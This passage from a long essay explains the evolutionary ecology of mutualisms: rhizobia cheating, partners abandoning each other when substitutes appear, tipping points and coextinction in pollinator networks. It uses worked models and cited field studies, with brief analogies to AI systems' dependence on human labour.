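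Legumes are more consistent, but their nodules can shelter cheats. The soybean experiment used one strain per nodule. If a nodule contains both helpers and cheats, cutting off its oxygen harms both, and any reward to the nodule benefits both. *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* says nodules usually hold the descendants of a single bacterium, whereas *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* predicts that natural nodules contain mixed populations. How well sanctions work in the field depends partly on which is right.

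Discriminating against cheats also has drawbacks. *Managing Friends and Foes* finds a trade-off between sanctioning rhizobia in mixed nodules and defending against attackers. Fig species that strongly sanction wasps that fail to pollinate them have floral traits that limit how many seeds they can set. A host that rarely meets cheats may therefore do better by tolerating them.

### How common is cheating?

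Biologists disagree about how common cheating is. Ferriere (2002) described it as "rampant in most mutualisms" and noted that some cheats have long evolutionary histories with their hosts. But *Scent of a Symbiont*, a review of rhizobia and their hosts, cites a meta-analysis in which mutations that harmed the plant usually made the bacteria less competitive too, and mutations that helped the bacteria at the plant's expense were rare.

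Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cheat. Bacterial strains that fix little nitrogen are common in some soils, but they are successful cheats only if they reproduce more than good helpers do, and counting them cannot show whether they do.

Cheats can also persist when they grow more slowly than helpers. Bacteria divide within hours, while their hosts take months or years to reproduce, so mutation keeps producing new cheats. In the half-targeted example, the growth rate of cheats is 0.15 lower than that of helpers. If helpers mutate into cheats at a rate of 0.001 per unit of time, cheats settle at $0.001/0.15$, or about 0.7% of the population. If weaker sanctions reduced the difference in growth rates to 0.01, cheats would settle at 10%, although helpers would still grow faster.

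The wild legume *Acmispon strigosus* seems to fit this picture. *Microbial mutualists parted ways with this host plant* (Yoder, 2020) discusses a genetic survey in which the plant's rhizobia had repeatedly evolved into strains that no longer helped it. A strong majority of the strains living in close association with the plant still did. Some of the others may do better outside the partnership, which would mean they had left it rather than cheated, but how they fare there is largely unknown.

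### Why being needed is not enough

It may seem that bacteria that cannot live without a plant would evolve to treat it well. Suppose that, without sugar, their deaths exceed births by 0.3 per unit of time. With a general reward, the growth rates become

$$\text{helpers: } bx - c - 0.3 \qquad\qquad \text{cheats: } bx - 0.3$$

The 0.3 lowers both rates equally, so cheats spread as fast as before. The only difference is that the bacteria now begin to die out once fewer than 75% of them help. Their dependence on the plant makes the loss of helpers fatal but doesn't prevent it, because natural selection acts on differences between strains, and all the strains need the plant equally.

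The plant protects itself by sending more sugar to the strains that feed it. Samuel Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because machines would need people, but he left out the condition that people favor the machines that help them. In Lo and Zhao's model, this condition depends on which AI systems people choose to restore after a failure.

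## What happens when a partner's service becomes available elsewhere

A clover plant feeds the bacteria in its roots because they supply it with nitrogen, but it can also take up nitrogen from fertiliser. Fertiliser is an alternative supply, meaning a source of a partner's service other than the partner itself. Wind is one for some plants that insects pollinate, and robots would be one for AI systems that now rely on human labour. An obligate species becomes facultative if it has enough of an alternative supply. Whether it goes on supporting its partner then depends on how much that support reduces its own growth.

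### How much of the service a species needs to replace

The two obligate species that died out together below a threshold of 0.127 million can serve as an illustration. Suppose that species $N$ now also gets the service from outside, in an amount equal to what $E$ million partners would provide:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = N\left(-0.1 + \frac{M+E}{1+M+E} - 0.1N\right)$$

The equation for $M$ does not change, so $M$ still cannot live without $N$. The numbers are invented, but the fraction has the same form as the one in Hoek and colleagues' yeast model.

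If $M$ disappears, a sparse population of $N$ can grow only when $E/(1+E)$ is above 0.1, that is, when $E$ exceeds 0.111. Above that level, $N$ settles at $10E/(1+E) - 1$.

| Alternative supply, $E$ | $N$ without $M$ | $N$ with $M$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7.87 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 7.90 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 7.99 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 8.16 |
| 7.87 | 7.87 | 8.40 |

The original pair had 7.87 million $M$ at equilibrium. $N$ can survive alone if a substitute provides little more than 1% of their service. A substitute for about an eighth of it ($E = 1$) supports 4 million $N$, roughly half as many as before. Because the benefit saturates, the first few units of a substitute provide most of it, so $N$ can survive without its partner long before anything fully replaces $M$.

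The equation assumes that $N$ does not deplete the alternative supply at any population size, but many real substitutes do run down with use. If each individual had access to $E/(1+N)$ instead of $E$, a supply of 1 would support only 1.7 million. The minimum of 0.111 would stay the same, because a sparse population uses very little.

A modest alternative also makes the pair safer, as long as $N$ keeps supporting $M$. Once $E$ exceeds 0.125, $N$ living alone is numerous enough for even a few $M$ to increase, so the threshold disappears. After a disaster that killed 99% of both species, the original pair would have died out, but a pair with this much outside help would recover.

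### When leaving pays

A species that could live without its partner may still do better with it. Suppose that feeding $M$ lowers the per-capita growth rate of $N$ by 0.1, and that $M$ serves only the individuals that feed it. A strain of $N$ that stops feeding $M$ saves 0.1 and loses

$$\frac{M+E}{1+M+E} - \frac{E}{1+E} = \frac{M}{(1+E)(1+M+E)}$$

With 7.87 million $M$, this loss is 0.40 at $E = 1$ and 0.17 at $E = 3$. The strain can spread only when $E$ is above about 4.8, where the loss drops below 0.1. Between 0.111 and 4.8, $N$ could survive without $M$ but grows faster by keeping it. The more feeding $M$ slows $N$'s growth, the lower the value of $E$ at which the strain can spread. If feeding $M$ reduced $N$'s growth rate by 0.3, the strain could spread once $E$ exceeded 1.5.

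Ending the partnership would harm $M$ far more than $N$. At $E = 5$, $N$ settles at about 7.3 million with or without its partner, because it saves about as much as it loses. $M$ has no alternative, so if every $N$ stopped feeding it, $M$ would fall from 7.8 million to 1.2 million in 5 units of time and eventually die out. In practice the change would begin slowly, because the strain that stops feeding $M$ has an advantage of only 0.006 at first, which grows as $M$ becomes scarcer.

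A temporary shortage of partners can also end the partnership permanently. At $E = 3$, feeding $M$ is a net benefit when $M$ is abundant but not when there are fewer than 2.7 million. If a disease kept $M$ below that number for long enough, the strain that does not feed $M$ would take over, and $M$ could not recover.

An outside source of what the partners provide can make one partner independent before the other. In Hoek and colleagues' experiment, the tryptophan-needing yeast could live alone once the medium contained 2 micromolar tryptophan. The leucine-needing yeast required 32 micromolar leucine, and at that level their medium also contained 4 micromolar tryptophan. Between 2 and 4 micromolar tryptophan, only the leucine-needing strain was still obligate.

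In further simulations, two more strains arrived, one that makes both amino acids and one that makes neither. The strain that makes both took over when the medium supplied few amino acids, and the strain that makes neither took over when it supplied many. The original partnership resisted both newcomers only at intermediate levels. An alternative supply can therefore end a partnership of this kind, but so can a very poor environment, which can favour individuals that do everything themselves.

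### Clover in fertilised soil

A long-running experiment at the Kellogg Biological Station in Michigan compares plots that receive nitrogen fertiliser with plots that do not. *Long‐term nitrogen addition causes the evolution of less‐cooperative mutualists* (Weese, Heath and colleagues, 2015) tested rhizobia from both after 22 years. *Decoupled genomic elements and the evolution of partner quality in nitrogen‐fixing rhizobia* (Gordon, Klinger and colleagues, 2016) reports that the earlier study inoculated three species of clover with 28 strains from fertilised plots and 35 from unfertilised ones, one strain at a time. Plants that received strains from the fertilised plots produced 17–30% less biomass and contained less chlorophyll. Because each plant had only one strain, the difference must lie in the bacteria themselves and not in how many of them the soil held.

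Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026) later tested whole soil in *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*. They took 48 soil cores from six pairs of plots after 33 years of fertilisation and added a little of each to pots with clover seedlings. They gave the plants no nitrogen and harvested them after eight weeks. Plants with soil from the fertilised plots produced 55% less biomass than those with soil from the unfertilised plots.

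The researchers traced this loss to two changes of roughly equal size. In the fertilised field soil, clover's main partner was about a third as common relative to other rhizobia and their relatives, and seedlings were less likely to form nodules where it was rare. The bacteria that did form nodules were also worse partners. A set of symbiosis genes that earlier work had linked to poor performance was more than 28 times as common in nodules from fertilised soil. The equal split is a rough estimate because the effect of the inferior genes fell just short of statistical significance in the model that separated the two causes.

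These plants grew without fertiliser, so the experiment indicates that clover's rhizobia would be both rarer and less helpful if fertilising stopped. Nobody yet knows how quickly they would improve. Jennifer Lau, one of the researchers on both studies, told the LTER Network that only further experiments would show whether the rhizobia become cooperative again once fertilising ends.

The reason the bacteria became less helpful is also uncertain. The simplest explanation is that fertilised clover stops rewarding good strains, as $N$ does in the example. But Gordon and colleagues cite experiments in which legumes kept favouring good strains at high nitrogen, at least in the short term. Bedwell and colleagues suggest that other rhizobia may outcompete clover's partner in fertilised soil, or that other plants may crowd out the clover.

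This last possibility involves clover's competitors, which the equation leaves out. Fertiliser feeds them too, and a plant that gets nitrogen from bacteria loses its advantage when every plant around it has plenty. Moreno-García, Montaño-Centellas and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term nitrogen deposition reduces the diversity of nitrogen-fixing plants*, report a decline that fits this explanation. An alternative supply can therefore harm a species that no longer needs its partner, if its rivals use that supply better.

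More often, though, the species that receives the nutrient seems to gain. *Nutrient loading alters the performance of key nutrient exchange mutualisms* (Shantz, Lemoine and Burkepile, 2016) combined results from experiments on plants with root fungi, corals with algae, and similar pairs. In nearly every kind of environment, added nutrients benefited the partner that photosynthesises at the expense of the one it feeds. This matches the asymmetry in the equations, where the plant or alga can get nutrients elsewhere but its partner still needs its sugar.

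### Acacias behind fences

A service can also lose its value because the need for it disappears. The whistling-thorn acacia of East Africa houses ants in hollow thorns and feeds them nectar, and the ants attack animals that browse on the tree. In the equation, removing the browsers would raise the tree's growth rate without partners above −0.1 and leave $E$ at zero. The tree would benefit less from supporting its ants whether their service was available elsewhere or no longer needed.

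Palmer and colleagues (2008), in *Breakdown of an Ant-Plant Mutualism Follows the Loss of Large Herbivores*, studied 12 four-hectare plots in Kenya, six of which had been fenced for ten years to keep out wild herbivores heavier than 15 kg. Trees in the fenced plots produced fewer hollow thorns and working nectaries. These trees were an estimated 47 to 70 years old, so individual trees had reduced their rewards to ants within a decade. Natural selection had not had time to replace them with trees that offered less.

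The main defender, *Crematogaster mimosae*, depends heavily on those rewards. It normally occupies about half the trees, but its share was more than 30% lower behind the fences, and its colonies were 47% smaller. The remaining ants were also worse partners. Half as many came out to defend a tree when researchers disturbed it, and they tended sap-sucking scale insects on twice as many branches. The scale insects may have made up for some of the missing nectar, but they fed on the tree.

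A rival ant species, *Crematogaster sjostedti*, doubled its share of the trees and became the most common occupant. It nests in holes that beetle larvae bore in the stems, so it does not need the hollow thorns and has little use for the nectar. When the researchers removed it from some trees, beetle attacks fell by 77% over 18 months. Among more than 1,750 trees they followed for eight years, those with this ant grew more slowly and died at twice the rate of the others.

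The acacias reduced their rewards and attracted a parasite. The model rules out this outcome because it assumes that nothing takes the partner's place. Palmer and colleagues conclude that losing large herbivores is likely to harm the trees. They base this mainly on comparisons between trees with different ants. After ten years, the fenced and open plots still had similar densities of trees of the size they studied, so any harm to the population had not yet affected that measure.

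Trees occupied by one ant species, *Crematogaster nigriceps*, produced nearly as many thorns and nectaries behind the fences as outside them. This ant prunes its tree's buds, and the researchers suggest that pruning affects the tree much as browsing does. If so, the ant itself causes the damage that triggers the tree's rewards, and its food supply does not depend on browsers.

### Plants that left their fungi

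These experiments lasted for decades at most, and none of the partners disappeared completely. Evolutionary trees show what happens over millions of years. *Mutualisms in a changing world* (2010) distinguishes three ways a mutualism can break down. One partner can begin to exploit the other, a species can switch to a new partner, or it can abandon the mutualism and live without a partner.

In *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown*, Werner, Cornelissen and colleagues (2018) looked for switching and abandonment in the partnership between plants and arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, the most widespread root fungi. They compiled records for 3,736 species of seed plants and used a family tree to estimate which ancestors had the fungi. The common ancestor almost certainly did, and most lineages have kept them for more than 350 million years. The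 researchers estimate that plants have completely lost these fungi about 25 times.

They then recorded whether each species had another way to get the same nutrients. Some plants switched partners, as pines did when they took up a different group of fungi more than 200 million years ago. Others abandoned root partners and instead caught insects, parasitised other plants, or grew dense clusters of fine roots that extract scarce phosphorus. A statistical model that linked losing the fungi with having an alternative fitted the data far better than one in which the two evolved independently.

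| Old fungi | Alternative | Stability over evolutionary time |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | High |
| Yes | Yes | Lower |
| No | Yes | High |
| No | No | Low |

Some plants have neither the fungi nor an alternative, for example in the cabbage family and its relatives, but all these lineages arose within the past 30 million years. Older lineages of this kind probably died out or regained the fungi. Some living species may also have partners that biologists have yet to discover. One member of the cabbage family, for instance, turned out to get phosphate from an unrelated fungus.

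Plants with both are also less stable, which suggests that a species with a good substitute tends to drop one of the two. Only 131 species in the data had both arbuscular fungi and the type that pines use. The tendency applies mainly when the two provide the same thing. Legumes commonly keep both fungi and rhizobia, and the usual explanation is that the fungi mainly supply phosphorus while the bacteria supply nitrogen.

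Werner and colleagues found that some plant lineages acquired an alternative before losing their fungi, while others lost the fungi first, so the pattern does not prove that alternatives cause the loss. *Convergent losses of arbuscular mycorrhizal symbiosis in carnivorous plants* describes both sequences. *Brocchinia*, a relative of the pineapple, seems to have lost its fungi when it became carnivorous. In the order that includes sundews and Venus flytraps, an ancestor lost the fungi long before carnivory evolved. In such cases, an alternative determines which plants survive after the loss. Species that lost their fungi and then died out do not appear in the data, so nobody can say how many plants lost them without a substitute.

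The records also contain errors, because researchers can mistake other fungi for arbuscular ones or miss them in a root. But the conclusions barely changed when Werner and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the reports were wrong in each direction.

The fungi cannot live without plants, but they did not collapse when pines left the partnership, because thousands of other plant species still fed them. In the two-species example, $M$ dies out because $N$ is its only source of food. A partner that is obligate on a group of species is much safer than one that depends on a single species.

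### Gene loss and the way back

Some partners seem unable to separate. Aphids carry bacteria of the genus *Buchnera* inside their cells and pass them from mother to offspring. The bacteria make amino acids that plant sap lacks, and the aphid supplies nearly everything else. *Buchnera* has about 600 genes, compared with more than 4,000 in its free-living relative *E. coli*, and it cannot live outside an aphid.

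Such losses accumulate because natural selection preserves only the genes that an organism still needs. If the host reliably provides a nutrient, a bacterium with a broken gene for making that nutrient survives as well as any other. Later mutations may delete the gene. A single mutation can sometimes repair a broken gene but cannot recreate a deleted one. Bacteria sealed inside an insect also have little chance of acquiring a replacement from other species. In the population model, each loss lowers the rate at which the bacteria would grow without their partner, and the change is hard to reverse.

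Gene loss can also make leaving a partner permanent. *Comparative Phylogenomics Uncovers the Impact of Symbiotic Associations on Host Genome Evolution* found that several unrelated plant lineages that no longer host arbuscular fungi had lost genes specific to the symbiosis. A lineage that stops hosting fungi while an alternative is plentiful may therefore be unable to host them again when the alternative fails.

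A species that has lost a gene, however, depends on the service it can no longer perform, not necessarily on the partner that provides it. Hoek and colleagues' yeasts, for example, did not need each other in a rich medium. Werner and colleagues note that many insects have acquired a second symbiont while keeping the first, perhaps because each can specialise in a different task.

Finding a substitute can still be difficult. In *Post‐association barrier to host switching maintained despite strong selection*, Dinges, Lively and Bashey‐Visser studied nematode worms that depend on particular bacteria. They conclude that a dependent and highly specialised species has few acceptable partners and is harmed by losing its current one. This can prevent a switch even under strong selection for it.

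Dependence is easier to reverse in some bacteria. In *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium*, partners that relied on each other for amino acids faced stresses that threatened both. The mutualism broke down, and living independently offered a way to survive. These were laboratory partners, and their dependence had not deepened over millions of years as that of *Buchnera* has.

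### Is breakdown rare?

In 2017 the evolutionary ecologist Megan Frederickson argued that mutualisms rarely break down, contrary to a common view that they are always close to doing so. The plant data partly support her, since they show only about 25 complete losses of a partnership that has existed for more than 350 million years in so many lineages. Werner and colleagues also cite evolutionary trees of bacteria in which symbionts seldom stopped being mutualists, and those that did more often became free-living than parasitic.

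*Evolutionary Instability of Symbiotic Function in Bradyrhizobium japonicum* says that bacteria that hosts pick up from their surroundings often lose the ability to form partnerships. These bacteria spend part of their lives outside a host, where natural selection can favour traits that make them worse partners. *Buchnera* never lives outside its host, so it is not exposed to this selection.

A count of complete losses also misses smaller failures. Werner and colleagues counted only plants that lost all their arbuscular fungi and then persisted, so they regard 25 losses as a lower bound. The rhizobia in Michigan became much worse partners within decades, but that change would not count as a breakdown on an evolutionary tree. A few losses can also affect many species. Some 10–20% of plant species now live without arbuscular fungi, because the lineages that lost them went on to produce many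 new species.

Frederickson seems right about how often mutualisms end, and gene loss helps explain why the most intimate ones last. But both points concern partnerships that mostly had no good substitute. Catching insects or growing specialised roots takes many genetic changes, so alternatives seldom arise, and mutualisms would rarely break down even if species usually left their partners once they had one. The rate of breakdown among species that already have a substitute for the same service is more relevant, and in the plant data those species lost their old partners much more readily than the rest.

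## Tipping points and chains of extinction in networks of mutualists

A partnership can also fail even if neither species leaves it. Pesticides or a changing climate may make each partner slightly less beneficial to the other every year. Two obligate partners can survive this for a long time and then die out together.

### A slowly weakening benefit

Let the maximum benefit $b$ fall gradually in the equation for the obligate pair, with numbers again in millions:

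$$\frac{dN}{dt} = N\left(-0.1 + \frac{bM}{1+M} - 0.1N\right)$$

The equation for $M$ is the same with $N$ and $M$ exchanged. Two equal populations stop changing when $N^2 + (2-10b)N + 1 = 0$. The larger solution is the stable population size, and the smaller one is the threshold.

| Maximum benefit, $b$ | Threshold | Stable size | Loss of both populations that would be fatal | Time to make up half of a small shortfall |
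|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.127 | 7.87 | 98% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 2.62 | 85% | 4.3 |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 75% | 6.9 |
| 0.41 | 0.73 | 1.37 | 47% | 19 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | any | no recovery |

The threshold and the stable size meet at $b = 0.4$. This is a tipping point, the level of a slowly changing condition at which a stable state disappears and the system drops to another. Its location is hard to predict from past declines. The stable size falls by 0.62 million as $b$ goes from 0.5 to 0.45, and an ecologist who extended that decline in a straight line would expect extinction near $b = 0.29$, well below the true value of 0.4.

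Strengthening the benefit again may not restore the populations, because deaths still exceed births whenever partners are rare. Suppose both populations are at 1 million when $b$ drops from 0.4 to 0.35. They shrink slowly at first and stay above 0.38 million for about 33 units of time. Raising $b$ to 0.5 within that time would save them, but raising it later would not, even though both species were stable at $b = 0.5$ before the decline.

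To rescue two populations of size $N$ each, measured in millions, $b$ must exceed $(1+N)^2/(10N)$. This threshold is 1.21 when 100,000 of each species remain and more than 10 when 10,000 remain. At 10,000, it would be easier to add individuals of both species or reduce their death rates than to raise $b$ that far.

Bad years can end the partnership before $b$ reaches 0.4, because the threshold rises as $b$ approaches that value and smaller losses become fatal. *Tipping Points in Seed Dispersal Mutualism Driven by Environmental Stochasticity* (Feng, Qiu and Wang, 2024) added random variation in death rates to Hale and colleagues' model of plants and seed-carrying animals. Larger variation usually made extinction more likely and quicker. But random variation could also lift a sparse pair of populations over the threshold, most often when the variation was moderate.

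The speed of change can also matter. If a disaster leaves 300,000 of each species while $b$ is 1, both recover and pass 380,000 after about 2 units of time. If $b$ falls to 0.5 before then, the threshold rises above their numbers and they die out, whereas they would have survived a slower fall. *Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks* (2023) treats speed as a separate cause of collapse in models of plants and pollinators.

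### Many plants and many pollinators

Most pollinators visit several plant species, and most plants have several pollinators. The usual model gives each species its own equation. For plant species $i$ it is

$$\frac{dP_i}{dt} = P_i\left(r_i - \sum_j c_{ij}P_j + \frac{\sum_k \gamma_{ik}A_k}{1 + h\sum_k \gamma_{ik}A_k}\right)$$

The first sum represents crowding by the plant's own species and by other plants. The second adds up the help from every animal species $k$, where $\gamma_{ik}$ is zero if the two species never interact. The total benefit levels off at $1/h$. The animals have matching equations. Many versions of the model also include a small amount of immigration so that a lost species can return when conditions improve.

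Ecologists have recorded which species visit which in many places, and modellers use these records to decide which $\gamma_{ik}$ are above zero. This literature calls the resulting networks "real", although modellers usually have to choose the growth rates and interaction strengths themselves.

These patterns tend to be nested, meaning that specialists interact with a subset of the generalists' partners. For example, a network is perfectly nested if bee 1 visits plants 1 to 4, bee 2 visits plants 1 to 3, bee 3 visits plants 1 and 2, and bee 4 visits only plant 1. It would be less nested if bee 4 had a fifth plant to itself.

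In *The Resilience of Plant–Pollinator Networks*, Bascompte and Scheffer (2023) review a simulation they published with Jelle Lever and Egbert van Nes in 2014. The four researchers gradually raised the death rate of all pollinators in model communities, typically with 25 plant and 25 pollinator species. Communities with a random pattern of visits lost their pollinators in several steps. Nested communities with the same number of interactions kept their pollinators until the death rate was higher, then lost them all at once.

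Both results have the same cause. Two bee species that visit the same plant compete for its nectar, but each also helps the other by keeping the plant alive. As conditions worsen, this indirect help comes to outweigh the competition. The bees then survive at death rates that neither could withstand alone, but both go extinct if the plant does. Having many pollinator species is therefore less of a safeguard than it seems if they all depend on the same plants.

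In nested communities, the death rate also had to fall further below the point of collapse before pollinators returned. But nested communities withstood higher death rates than random ones before collapsing, and they generally began to recover at higher death rates too. Their main drawback is that no early extinctions give warning of a collapse. *Facultative mutualisms*, a study of species that form habitat for others, suggests a similar trade-off, in which partners help such species resist stress but make a sudden collapse possible.

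How abruptly a network collapses depends heavily on how the modeller divides the benefits of mutualism among partners. In *Critical slowing down as early warning for the onset of collapse* (2014), Dakos and Bascompte simulated 79 recorded networks of plants with pollinators or seed-carrying animals. They made all the species obligate and weakened every interaction in small steps until nothing survived. At first they assumed that a species with ten partners gets a tenth as much from each as a species with one, so every species loses benefits in proportion to the weakening. The first extinctions came abruptly in all 79 networks, but for ten of them the researchers had redrawn the random coefficients until this happened.

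They then assumed that a partner provides the same benefit to every species, so generalists gained more in total. Specialists tended to disappear first, and the onset was abrupt in only 21 of the 79. Real communities probably lie somewhere between these assumptions, but nobody has measured enough interaction strengths to say where.

### Two equations in place of dozens

If all the plants and all the pollinators tend to rise and fall together, two equations might be enough. Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting tipping points in mutualistic networks through dimension reduction*, replaced the plants with one average population, $P$, and the pollinators with another, $A$. Leaving out immigration, their equations are

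$$\frac{dP}{dt} = P\left(r - cP + \frac{\gamma_P A}{1+h\gamma_P A}\right)$$

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A\left(r - \kappa - cA + \frac{\gamma_A P}{1+h\gamma_A P}\right)$$

The extra death rate $\kappa$ (kappa) represents pesticides, disease and similar pressures on the pollinators.

Suppose $r = 0.3$, $c = 1$, $h = 0.2$ and both values of $\gamma$ are 2. With $\kappa = 0$, both populations settle at 3.05. The pollinators become obligate when $\kappa$ passes 0.3, but neither population changes abruptly there. The pollinators decline to 0.71 as $\kappa$ approaches 1.39, then die out. The plants survive because they are facultative, but they drop from 1.4 to 0.3. With so few plants, the pollinators can return only if $\kappa$ falls below 0.84. The earlier pair could not recover from very small numbers at any realistic benefit, but here the pollinators can because the plants survive.

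Jiang and colleagues compared the two-equation model with full simulations of 59 recorded networks. According to Moore (2018), in *Predicting tipping points in complex environmental systems*, a commentary on their paper, the small model accurately predicted the full model's tipping point, but it needed an average that gave more weight to well-connected species. Recovery lagged when the researchers raised the pollinators' death rate, as in the example, but not when they removed pollinators from the network.

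This is a good result for the method, but the small model was predicting the behavior of a larger model, not of a real ecosystem. The small model also cannot represent partial collapse. *Landscape quantifies the intermediate state and transition dynamics in ecological networks* describes a state between full abundance and collapse that appears in the many-species equations, but finds no values of the coefficients that produce it in the two-variable version. *Extinction Chains Reveal Intermediate Phases Between the Safety and Collapse* makes the related criticism that such averages treat all species as equally threatened, and develops a method that predicts a separate tipping point for each species.

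Ecologists already use these models to make forecasts. Bhandary, Deb and Dutta (2023), in *Rising temperature drives tipping points in mutualistic networks*, simulated 139 recorded networks and found a risk of rapid collapse at higher temperatures where mutualism was weak. *Warming demands extensive tropical but minimal temperate management in plant-pollinator networks* (2025) bases its conclusion about the two regions on 11 networks. The regional contrast may well be right, but any predicted date or temperature for a collapse depends on interaction strengths that the modellers had to assume.

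### Warning signs

Slower recovery from small disturbances may warn of an approaching tipping point. In the last column of the first table, recovery takes 19 times as long at $b = 0.41$ as at $b = 1$. Ecologists call this critical slowing down. It can be detected in ordinary population counts, because a population that recovers slowly still shows the effects of each disturbance at the next count.

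If the same random disturbances affect both species, the correlation between counts one unit of time apart is 0.50 at $b = 1$, 0.85 at $b = 0.5$ and 0.96 at $b = 0.41$. The fluctuations also become about four times as large relative to population size. These warning signs do not precede every limit; for example, they do not appear before runaway growth in the linear model of two facultative partners.

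Dakos and Bascompte looked for both signs in their 79 networks by comparing the start of each simulation with the last step before the first extinction. Variability rose in every species. Correlation rose in most species, and in every network when they added the species together. Specialists usually gave the strongest signals, mainly because they were the first to die out. A specialist's signal may therefore indicate only that the specialist itself is in danger, so the researchers suggest watching some generalists too.

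The test was much easier than monitoring a real community. The simulated populations fluctuated only slightly around a steady state, and the researchers averaged 20 runs at each point. A field ecologist has one noisy record and doesn't know how close the tipping point is. The signs also appeared, mostly in individual species, when collapse began gradually. A rising signal may therefore mean that a community is losing its ability to recover, without showing that a sudden collapse is near.

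Fluctuations may also indicate which species would be lost. In *Foreseeing the future of mutualistic communities beyond collapse*, Lever, van de Leemput and colleagues (2020) note that recovery slows only for disturbances that push a community toward the approaching threshold. If two bees and one plant increasingly fluctuate together while other species recover quickly, those three will probably change most in a collapse. Bascompte and Scheffer expect this method to work less well where competition is strong compared with mutualism.

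Experimenters have detected slowing down before collapse in yeast, in plankton and in a whole lake. Bascompte and Scheffer knew of no such test on plants and their pollinators, and more recent work has not provided one. *Utilizing Causal Network Markers to Identify Tipping Points ahead of Critical Transition* (2025) tries a new signal on a simulated mutualistic network. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports a negative result for collapsing honey bee colonies. This result is discouraging because a hive, though it is one species and not a network, is easier to monitor than a meadow.

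Hoek and colleagues point to the type of interaction as a different warning sign. Their two yeasts came to need each other before a poorer food supply killed both, so growing dependence would warn of collapse. To use this sign, an ecologist would have to know how many individuals of each species could live without the other species, which is rarely known in nature.

### Removing species one at a time

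Coextinction is the loss of a species because another species it depended on has died out. The simplest way to estimate it, which requires no growth rates, is to delete a species from a list of which species visit which, delete any species left without partners, and repeat.

In the network of four bees and four plants, the order of removal makes a large difference:

| Bees removed | Plants left, specialists removed first | Plants left, generalists removed first |
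|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Bee 1 visits every plant, so every plant has a partner as long as that bee remains. Removing bee 1 first leaves plant 4 with no visitors. Even then, plants disappear no faster than bees.

Jane Memmott, Nickolas Waser and Mary Price found much the same in 2004, when they applied the method to two large recorded networks. Plants disappeared fastest when they removed the best-connected pollinators first, but even then the decline was no worse than linear. They attributed this tolerance to nestedness and to the number of pollinators each plant had. They recommended special protection for bumblebees and some solitary bees because these were the best-connected pollinators.

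Memmott and her colleagues' method and Lever's simulation seem to disagree about whether nested networks are safe, but they apply different kinds of stress. Memmott and her colleagues removed pollinators one by one and left the others unharmed. Lever's simulation put every pollinator under stress at once, so the generalists that would have kept the plants going were weakening too. Nestedness protects a network well against the loss of a few specialists, but much less well against a pressure that affects all the pollinators.

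The deletion rule also assumes that a species with one partner left survives as well as a species with ten. In the two-species example, losing a little over 60% of the benefit drove both species extinct, so an obligate plant could die out while it still had some pollinators. The rule would be even more misleading for a factory, which may stop if a single essential input is missing. The rule can also overstate losses, because it counts a plant as lost when it has no pollinators left, even if it can pollinate itself or spread by cloning.

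Models with population dynamics can produce losses that do not appear in models that only delete species from a network. In Denk and Hallatschek's simulation of species scattered over many patches, removing a few species could drive all the others extinct, even though each remaining species still had dozens of partners. *The Identification of Patterns in the Relation Between Biodiversity and Mutualistic Ecosystem* (2025) examined 24 recorded networks by removing species in order and recalculating average abundance and the tipping point. Some networks contained redundant species, while in others every species appeared essential.

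Coextinction also changes which species are at risk. Bascompte and Scheffer describe a study of seven pollination networks that combined forecasts of plants lost to climate change by 2050 and 2080 with the chains of coextinctions that would follow. A plant's location best predicted whether climate change would eliminate it directly, but the network it belonged to became the best predictor once the study included coextinctions.

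Animals that lose a flower often switch to another, which ecologists call rewiring. If the remaining bees in the small example always took over abandoned plants, all four plants would survive until the last bee was gone, no matter which bees disappeared first. Christopher Kaiser-Bunbury and colleagues (2010) allowed for switching in two recorded networks and found them more robust than networks with fixed links. They still warned that losing the most strongly interacting species could cause a sudden collapse.

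Switching replaces lost partners more fully than it replaces the help they gave. A bee's time is limited, so it visits each plant species less often when it serves more of them, and it may bring them pollen from the wrong species. Simulations therefore probably underestimate extinctions if they give every plant that has lost its pollinators an equally effective new one, and probably overestimate them if they leave out switching. Experiments could narrow this range, but so far researchers have forced pollinators to switch only in a few small systems, for example by covering a plant's flowers with mesh.

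### Evidence from the field

The best evidence for tipping comes from the yeast experiments described earlier. These used pairs of microbes in well-mixed laboratory cultures, where a shared collapse is easiest to produce and observe.

Coral reefs are a clear example of collapse after a mutualism breaks down. Corals depend on algae that live in their tissue, and in water that is too warm they lose the algae and turn white. *Facultative mutualisms* cites this bleaching as an example of collapse after an obligate partnership breaks down. Feng and colleagues cite the Great Barrier Reef, where bleaching in 2016 and 2017 led to a shift from coral to algae. But the cause there was extreme heat, not a slow decline in the benefits the partners gave each other. To demonstrate hysteresis, researchers would also need to show that such reefs fail to recover in water that corals previously tolerated.

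Ecologists do not seem to have documented the sudden collapse of a whole pollination network. Dakos and Bascompte wrote that they were "largely ignorant" of whether abrupt collapses are the rule or the exception, and nine years later Bascompte and Scheffer still described field tests of the theory as a major challenge. The long records that exist show gradual decline. Burkle and colleagues (2013) revisited a woodland community in Illinois that a naturalist had surveyed some 120 years earlier. Half of the bee species had disappeared and pollination had become poorer, but the network had not collapsed.

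Confirmed coextinctions are also hard to find, and some supposed cases turn out to be wrong. Biologists believed that one species of louse had died out with its host, the passenger pigeon, until they found it living on the band-tailed pigeon. Many other apparently dependent species may also have alternative hosts that nobody has noticed.

The shortage of observed cases is only weak evidence that cascades are rare, because surveys would still count long-lived plants as survivors after their last pollinator had gone, as with yuccas that have lost their moths. Counting seedlings would reveal the loss sooner than counting adult plants.

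## Parasites that change their hosts' behaviour, and whether AI systems do something similar

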